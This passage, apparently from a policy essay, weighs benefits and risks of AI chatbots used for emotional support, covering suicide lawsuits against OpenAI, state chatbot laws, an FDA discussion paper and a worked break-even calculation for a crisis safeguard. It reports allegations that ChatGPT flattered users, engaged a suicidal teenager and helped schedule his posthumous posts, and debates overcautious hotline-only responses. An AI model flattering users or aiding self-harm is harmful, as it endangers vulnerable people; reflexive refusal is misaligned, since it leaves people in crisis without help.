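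| Availability at any hour | Enforced breaks | Help at three in the morning |

The families probably have their strongest case against flattery, because users would lose very little without it. Their case against constant availability is the weakest, because that is the main benefit for some people. Memory is harder to judge, since OpenAI now uses notes about earlier conversations to recognise danger.

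Of the two changes the Raines requested, an automatic cut-off might leave a child alone in a crisis, whereas an alert, despite its drawbacks, could bring in a person who can help. OpenAI has since introduced such alerts, which suggests they were feasible, though they often failed in Common Sense Media's tests.

### Thirty-three lawsuits

In February 2026 a judge grouped Raine with 11 other California cases against OpenAI. OpenAI supported grouping them, and the Raine family opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until the courts assigned a trial judge. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

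The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs in the other three survived, so the figure of 33 is not a count of deaths.

No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases, and the benefit-risk test may never apply to them. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the strict rules for products. The families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI behaved unreasonably. Under the benefit-risk test, a company can lose even if it took reasonable care, because the jury judges the design rather than the company's conduct.

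Settlements can also prevent a ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including one about a 14-year-old who died by suicide. No jury in those cases will decide whether a safer chatbot was feasible or what other users would have lost with one.

One of the newest cases against OpenAI concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI can't rely on prior risk factors as it does in Raine. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic emperor. It also alleges that he asked in late March whether he should kill himself, and that in April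 ChatGPT helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

Preventing the first part would be difficult. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports his father's observation that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, but these are ordinary words in a discussion of ancient ethics. A filter that treated them as danger signs would interrupt many philosophy students. The later messages are very different because, if the allegations are accurate, refusing to schedule a suicidal child's posthumous posts and alerting someone would have barely affected other users.

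Mathias died two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in the earlier cases, so he was presumably using a newer one. If the family is right about what ChatGPT wrote, replacing GPT-4o can't have solved the whole problem.

In April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). California's product test matters here because it protects bystanders as well as users, and the mother had accepted no risk in return for a benefit. Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share large identical passages, so they do not represent eight independent investigations.

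### What lawmakers have estimated

Lawmakers don't appear to have estimated what users would lose under the GUARD Act or California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243. A legislature, unlike a jury looking back at one injury, sets rules for everyone in advance, so we might expect it to make such an estimate.

The GUARD Act, the Senate bill that Omary and Huddleston oppose, would bar under-18s from companion chatbots. Such an estimate matters most for this bill, because a ban removes all of the benefit along with the harm. Supporters could argue that the benefit is close to zero, and the trials of companion apps provide some evidence for that. But those trials mostly studied adults, and a small average effect could hide a few teenagers who have good reason to depend on a chatbot.

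California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, allows companion chatbots but regulates them. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, such as referring users to a crisis line, and must remind children to take breaks. Users would probably lose much less under these rules than under a ban. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made each year. This count is a poor measure of success because a company whose chatbot recommended a crisis line at every mention of sadness would report the most referrals. To judge the law, California would also need to know how many people called and how many stopped confiding in anyone.

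Virginia's legislature asked its technology commission, JCOTS, to study two chatbot bills. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) acknowledges little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It weighs the dangers of doing nothing against those of untested rules and concludes that lawmakers should act anyway. It bases this partly on experience with social media, where companies' voluntary promises achieved little and a lack of public data delayed action.

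The commission's summary gives no estimate of lost benefits, but one could start from a survey it cites, in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. If Virginians are typical, a badly written law could make these conversations worse for roughly a million adults in the state.

Acting without an estimate can still be reasonable if the rule is cheap and easy to reverse. JCOTS recommends requiring companies to disclose more information, letting users choose some settings, and reviewing any law after it takes effect. A review could correct a bad rule, but only if someone has collected comparable figures from before the law. Nobody planned well for that comparison with the antidepressant warnings, and researchers are still arguing about them 20 years later.

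Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Ten of those laws have specific rules for minors, which reflects federal policy as well as judgements about who is in danger. A White House order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. JCOTS also found documented harm among adults.

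### Would more liability save lives?

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that companies can't prevent every suicide, so they will protect themselves if courts blame them for each one. Miers and Yeh predict that chatbots will recite a hotline number at the first sign of distress or end the conversation, that people who wanted someone to talk to will feel ashamed or give up, and that companies will stop investing in better ways to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. They suggest that lawmakers consider a legal shield like Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

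Miers and Yeh's evidence that chatbots help is weak, since it includes the 30 Replika users who credited the app with stopping a suicide attempt. They also overstate the legal danger when they write that liability attaches to "any conversation later linked to harm". Under California's test, a family has to connect the death to the design, and the company can answer that a safer-looking design would have hurt other users, which is the harm Miers and Yeh worry about. But a company that expects to win may still change its product to avoid a long and embarrassing trial.

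Only part of their prediction fits how companies have behaved so far. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers after families sued, which is the kind of blunt response they predicted. But the newer chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested repeated their referrals less than older versions did, even as lawsuits accumulated. OpenAI has also added parental alerts and better detection since the Raines sued. It might have done so anyway, but these changes are hard to reconcile with the claim that liability discourages investment in safety.

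Meyer (2026), in *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, wants more lawsuits and compares AI companies to tobacco companies, whose executives knew their products were dangerous and hid it. Her main argument is about incentives. In a study she cites, people preferred flattering chatbots and were more likely to plan to use them again, even though the flattery made their behaviour worse. A company that removes the flattery may therefore lose customers. She adds that OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and, according to The New Yorker, delivered one or two percent.

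The argument about incentives is good, and it fits the trial in which people grew more attached to a chatbot without becoming better off. The comparison with tobacco is much weaker. Researchers have measured how many people smoking kills, but nobody knows whether assistants raise or lower the number of suicides, and Meyer doesn't discuss the people assistants might help. She also quotes Altman saying that a more cautious model "won't have the magic that people like so much", but he was talking about a model that never says anything it isn't completely sure of, which is a different problem from flattery.

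Meyer also cites the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman had been exchanging messages with ChatGPT before the attack. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. What a company knew is central to a negligence claim but matters much less under California's product test.

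Some of the remedies she proposes would be worthwhile however many deaths there turn out to be. For example, she proposes that when a company withdraws a model for excessive flattery, it should directly tell everyone who used the model and show them which messages came from it. This would cost little and might help someone who still believes what the model told them.

Both sides have a sound argument about incentives. Suppose flattery earns a company $50 million a year and contributes to ten deaths. Without liability, the company has a financial reason to keep it. If the company must pay $13 million in court for each death, it will owe $130 million and should remove the flattery, as Meyer would want.

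Now suppose that talking at length with people in crisis saves 20 lives a year and contributes to five deaths. The company pays $65 million for the deaths and receives nothing for the lives saved, so it replaces the conversations with a hotline number. If the hotline number saves nobody, there are 15 more deaths a year overall. This is the best argument for Miers and Yeh's position, and it holds even if juries are sensible and unbiased.

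California's test could in principle distinguish the two cases, because the company could defend the long conversations by proving that they prevent more deaths than they cause. No company can prove that yet, because nobody has measured it. Putting the burden of proof on companies gives them a reason to run the trials, and a blanket shield would take that reason away. Lawmakers could preserve it by shielding only companies that have tested their safeguards and published the results, but they would have to decide what counts as an adequate test.

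## Can a general-purpose assistant be given a drug-style benefit-risk assessment?

A regulator probably couldn't produce a reliable overall assessment of ChatGPT or Claude. But it could assess one use at a time, such as emotional support for adults, and one change at a time, such as a stronger crisis safeguard. The usual objections to assessing assistants are weaker for these narrower assessments, although most of the data required don't exist yet.

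### No single intended use

People use an assistant to draft letters, check symptoms and talk about wanting to die, and each use has its own benefits and risks. A regulator who adds these into one total learns very little, because enough time saved on paperwork will outweigh almost any number of deaths.

Some therefore argue that regulators should leave general-purpose systems alone and regulate particular uses of them, such as a therapy app or a program that calculates insulin doses. The FDA takes roughly this approach. In August 2026 its device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through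 FDA review. Innolitics gives the example of UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc talks to patients through a language model, but a fixed protocol and a supervising clinician control what it does.

Regulating by use works well when each use has its own product, but an assistant's uses share one model and often one conversation, as when a teenager's questions about Stoic philosophy turn into questions about suicide. The best solution is to define a use by what people do with the assistant, whatever its maker intended. OpenAI already estimates how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it could pick out those conversations and study them separately.

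Another option is to make companies split the product. Stanford HAI (2025), a letter to the FDA from researchers at Stanford and two other institutions, proposes that developers designate a separate version of a chatbot for therapy. Regulators would then have a clearly defined product to assess. But someone in distress may well stay in the conversation they already have open, and the researchers expect people to keep using ordinary models for support, so the ordinary version would still need an assessment.

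### Versions that change and data that companies keep

Natalizumab has not changed since the FDA approved it in 2004, so two decades of evidence all concern one product. But the results of a one-year study of an assistant may come out after the developer has withdrawn the model.

Device regulators have a partial answer in the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a company and the FDA agree in advance which changes the company may make and how it will test them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes such plans as one way to handle expected changes without a new application. They suit changes in what an assistant writes, because a company can rerun the same test conversations overnight. Innolitics has suggested doing this every night to catch a supplier that changes its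 model without telling anyone.

Overnight tests can't detect slow effects on people, such as growing dependence. But frequent releases give researchers repeated chances to compare people using a new version with similar people still using the old one.

OpenAI also holds the conversations, the user numbers and the complaints. Drug companies hold their trial data, but they must submit it to get permission to sell a drug, and OpenAI needs no such permission. The FDA has suggested a voluntary arrangement called a Foundation Model Device Master File. A foundation model is a general model, such as GPT-5, on which other companies build products. The developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications. Filing would not authorise any use of the model (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

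The FDA admits that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics's list of the file's contents also includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in healthcare, but not the information that matters most here, which is how many people in crisis talk to the model and what happens to them afterwards.

### Benefits without a unit, bystanders and self-chosen doses

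Drug regulators also have to compare outcomes that share no natural unit, as when they weighed relapses of multiple sclerosis against a brain infection. An assistant is harder to assess because its benefits are too many to list. Restricting the assessment to one use leaves only a handful of benefits, so analysts can apply the weighting methods used for drugs. The choice of unit can still reverse the answer, as in the worked example below.

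Some of the people affected never use the product, like the woman whose husband killed her in Maine. The FDA has a precedent for counting them, since its assessments of opioid painkillers include overdoses among people who never had a prescription. A regulator could therefore add rows to the effects table for relatives and strangers, but measuring those effects is harder. If a man confides in ChatGPT and stops calling his sister, she may be lonelier, but a trial that compares users with non-users would miss this and might even include her in the control group. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning whole towns instead of individuals, but they would need many towns.

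Users also choose their own "dose", so comparing heavy users with light ones reveals little about the effect of the hours. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to 14 hours a day. A company could instead show break reminders to a random half of its users and calculate:

Effect of an hour a day = difference in outcome between the groups ÷ difference in their daily hours of use

Suppose the reminders cut use by half an hour a day and loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations. Each daily hour of use would then add about 0.1 standard deviations of loneliness. This estimate would be wrong if the reminders also affected loneliness in other ways, such as by making some people feel rebuked. It also applies only to people who respond to the reminders, and the most dependent users may ignore them.

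### How far the FDA has gone

In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that the experts wanted the agency to treat products sold directly to consumers differently from those that clinicians prescribe, and wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products. The FDA was particularly concerned about "AI therapists" and, according to Mondaq, stressed the difference between systems that a clinician supervises and those that diagnose or treat people on their own.

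The August 2026 paper goes further by ranking each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information, to telling people what to do, to acting with or without supervision. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In the examples that Innolitics reports, recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone how to adjust their insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides words. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the ranking. By this reasoning, the schedule that ChatGPT allegedly drew up for Bowen Wan for stopping her epilepsy drug would rank high.

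The FDA also recognises that a device can be too cautious. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms of sending people for care they don't need, including anxiety and a gradual loss of trust. A regulator who accepts this can't assume that a crisis safeguard does no harm.

Before a device went on sale, its maker would put it through a "competency" assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Standard tests would cover safety, clinical skill and whether performance holds up across different users and phrasings, with extra tests for software that carries out tasks by itself. The maker would then choose a way to confirm the results in realistic conditions:

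| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers real questions from past patients |
| Shadow deployment | It runs alongside real care, but nobody acts on its answers |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to it |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its handling of real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial |

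Only a prospective study can measure whether patients are better off, but the FDA says not every device would need one. The comparison with doctors is a poor justification for skipping such a study. A newly qualified doctor can practise without a trial of her own because she mostly prescribes treatments others have tested, but when a chatbot offers emotional support, the conversation is itself the treatment. Stanford HAI researchers similarly say that benchmarks "cannot be used to make claims about human clinical outcomes".

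Lenz (2026), a device-regulation specialist, objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a company derives its pass mark from the product's design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for software whose answers vary. For emotional support, somebody would have to decide whether the aim is fewer deaths, better mood or a referral to a person, and an assistant could do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

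According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care people would probably get without it, which might be a delayed appointment or no care at all.

After a device goes on sale, its maker might repeat the benchmark tests, have independent clinicians review samples of conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks. For an assistant, this would be dangerous unless the monitoring measured what happens to users. A new model that raised the suicide rate by 1% among 1.2 billion people would cause about 20 extra deaths a week, and clinicians reading a sample of transcripts would be unlikely to notice the increase.

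### Where that leaves ordinary assistants

The paper covers medical devices, and most conversations with ChatGPT don't involve one. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that American law treats AI as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and that the FDA doesn't typically regulate general wellness information. Whether a product counts as a device therefore depends heavily on what the company says it is for. For example, MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give "wellness recommendations" and said it didn't have to submit the feature to the FDA first.

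Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the FDA doesn't say which functions count as devices and that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA's discussion paper isn't even draft guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

A small company that says its chatbot treats depression may have to prove it, while a company whose assistant has a billion users can avoid that requirement by making no such claim. According to the letter from Stanford HAI, 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health. Strict rules for therapy apps alone could lead some of these people to use assistants that no regulator has assessed.

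European law covers general-purpose models directly. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most powerful models set criteria for acceptable risk, usually tiers based on what a model can do, and proceed only if the risk meets them with a margin for error. The code doesn't appear to include a step for weighing benefits against a risk that fails the criteria. That is sensible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because its usefulness for everyday tasks such as writing letters shouldn't excuse that risk. It fits crisis conversations less well, because a cautious response can also lead to deaths.

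### More than 500 comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they disagree about, among other things, who should be responsible for a device's performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible because, they argue, those companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. California's supreme court gave much the same reason for making manufacturers justify their designs.

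The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, objects to the competency approach. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a device should pass tests of the particular tasks it will perform, because the word "competence" suggests a general, humanlike ability. That warning about the word is fair, but a list of tasks can't cover a product that people use for things nobody listed, which is why the FDA sought another approach.

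The Chamber also disputes the FDA's suggestion that a tool may be riskier when patients use it directly because they are less able than clinicians to spot a bad answer. It says the risk depends on how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person checks it first. We might therefore worry less about an app that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment. But even by the Chamber's standard, an assistant is risky when a person uses it alone at night, because nobody checks what it tells them.

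Its point about sharp boundaries is more persuasive. If a small difference in ranking triggers much heavier regulation, companies will design products to stay just inside the lighter category. They already have a reason to do this at the boundary between medical devices and wellness products.

People also disagree about whether monitoring can replace evidence gathered before a product goes on sale. Innolitics, which sells services to the companies that would save money this way, strongly favours the idea. It argues that trials can bankrupt a company before it earns anything and test only one version of a changing product. Lenz points out that the device centre has offered the same option in its general benefit-risk guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to allow it in practice.

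Few of these positions are new. After the advisory committee's first meeting on generative AI, in 2024, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update them (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). MedTech Dive reported that in a separate consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements.

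### A stronger safeguard for ten million adults

Suppose ten million American adults use an assistant for emotional support over a year. When it detects a crisis, it shows a hotline number and continues the conversation. The developer is considering a stronger safeguard, in which the assistant would ask about the user's immediate safety, offer to message a person they have chosen, and put off other topics until the user answers.

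The comparator is the same assistant with its current safeguard, which makes this an incremental comparison. This is the effects table for one year:

| Effect | Current safeguard | Stronger safeguard | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by suicide | About 1,420 | Empty | Users may be at higher risk than the average American |
| Hospital treatment for self-harm | Empty | Empty | No routine link between chatbot use and hospital records |
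| Depression, compared with no assistant | 0.44 standard deviations lower | Empty | One three-week trial with 60 ChatGPT users |
| Loneliness, compared with no assistant | Empty | Empty | Trials lacked the right comparison |
| Users wrongly interrupted | Empty | Empty | Only the developer could count them |
| Users in crisis who stop confiding | Empty | Empty | Some may confide in a person instead |
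| Harm to other people | Empty | Empty | Too rare for ordinary trials |

The figure of 1,420 comes from applying the average American suicide rate to ten million people. The column for the stronger safeguard is empty, even though companies have already released safeguards with some of the same features.

We can still calculate how much benefit the safeguard could cost before it does net harm. Suppose it prevents 1% of the deaths, or about 14 a year, and that each person who dies loses 30 healthy years:

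Break-even loss per user = deaths prevented × healthy years lost per death ÷ number of users

= 14 × 30 ÷ 10 million = 0.000042 healthy years, or about 22 minutes

By this measure, the safeguard does more harm than good if it deprives the average user of more than the equivalent of 22 minutes of full health a year. By comparison, access to the therapy app Mindsurf gave each woman in its trial about 0.024 healthy years, or roughly nine days. If an ordinary assistant helped people that much, and users who left lost the whole benefit, the safeguard would do net harm once it drove away 17,500 of the ten million users, or about one in 570. If it prevented 10% of the deaths, it could drive away 175,000 before doing net harm.

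But nobody has shown that ordinary assistants help people as much as Mindsurf did. If their emotional support doesn't improve health, as the month-long trial of an altered Llama model suggests, users who leave lose no health benefit and the safeguard passes easily. Without a measurement of benefit, a developer can't tell how cautious to be, so that gap matters as much as the missing count of deaths.

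The same safeguard looks much better when we measure in money. At $13 million per statistical life, preventing 14 deaths is worth $182 million, or about $18 per user. If users value the assistant at $10 a month, the safeguard could remove 15% of that value before doing net harm. When we count in healthy years, the limit is less than 0.2% of the benefit. A safeguard that removed 1% of the benefit would therefore be worthwhile if we measure in money but not if we count in healthy years.

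The two sums differ mainly because they assume very different benefits. At $100,000 per healthy year, a benefit as large as Mindsurf's is worth $2,400, which is 20 times what these users would pay for the assistant in a year. People may not realise how much good an app does them, or an ordinary assistant may do them much less good than Mindsurf. A regulator should publish both results, because a single figure would hide the difference.

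On Voorhoeve's view, both sums are mistaken because the depression of users who become severely depressed without the assistant could be weighed against a death, but other users' greater annoyance with it could not.

One calculation avoids these disputes by comparing deaths only with deaths. Suppose the safeguard lowers the risk of suicide by 10% for people in crisis who accept it, and raises it by 20% for those it puts off:

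Break-even share put off = 10 ÷ (10 + 20) = one in three

If the two groups start with the same risk, the safeguard causes more deaths than it prevents once it deters more than a third of people in crisis. These percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones, and the comparison wouldn't require anyone to put a value on an hour of comfort.

### Filling the empty cells

A company could start with adverse event reports, limited to serious harm such as a death or a hospital admission, so that ordinary conversations about suicidal thoughts don't make the useful cases hard to find.

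These reports would need denominators. For each version, the company could publish how many adults used it, how many showed signs of a crisis and how long they spent talking. Suppose 2 million people have intense emotional conversations with one version and the company receives 20 reports of hospital admissions, while the next version has 3 million such users and 60 reports. The number of reports has tripled, but the rate has doubled, from 10 to 20 per million. The higher rate would be a reason to investigate, though publicity might also have encouraged more people to report.

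Outsiders need to check the company's figures. Stanford HAI proposes an independent evaluator for mental health chatbots, similar to the US government institute that tests companies' facial recognition systems. The researchers also want access to the versions that users see, because most outside tests use a version for software developers, which may lack the memory and personality settings that shape a real conversation.

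The best source for the column on the stronger safeguard would be a staged rollout with a control group. Companies often release a change to some users before others. If a company chooses the first users at random, the rest form a control group at almost no extra cost. Staging the release also exposes fewer people if the change is harmful.

Suicide is so rare that even these trials would have to be huge. At the average American rate, researchers would need about 11 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in deaths. To detect a 1% fall, they would need more than a billion in each. But the safeguard only affects people whom the detector flags, so the company could randomize only those users, when it first flags them. If 1% of them would otherwise die within a year, 150,000 in each group would be enough to detect a 10% fall.

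In a trial, half of the users in crisis would get the new safeguard and the other half would keep the current one, so nobody would go without protection. Withholding the new safeguard would be wrong if it were known to save lives, but that isn't known, and it might cause deaths. A company that gives it to everyone is also experimenting on its users, without a control group. An independent board could follow the results and stop the trial early if one group did clearly worse, as boards do in drug trials.

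To count deaths and hospital admissions, researchers would have to link the company's records of which version each person used to their health records. An independent body could match the records and return only the totals for each group, without showing diagnoses to the company or conversations to the hospital. Many users would still refuse, particularly if they had told the assistant things they had told nobody else. Those who agreed might be less ill than those who didn't, so the results might not apply as well to other users. The comparison between the two groups would still be fair if researchers asked for permission before assigning anyone to a version.
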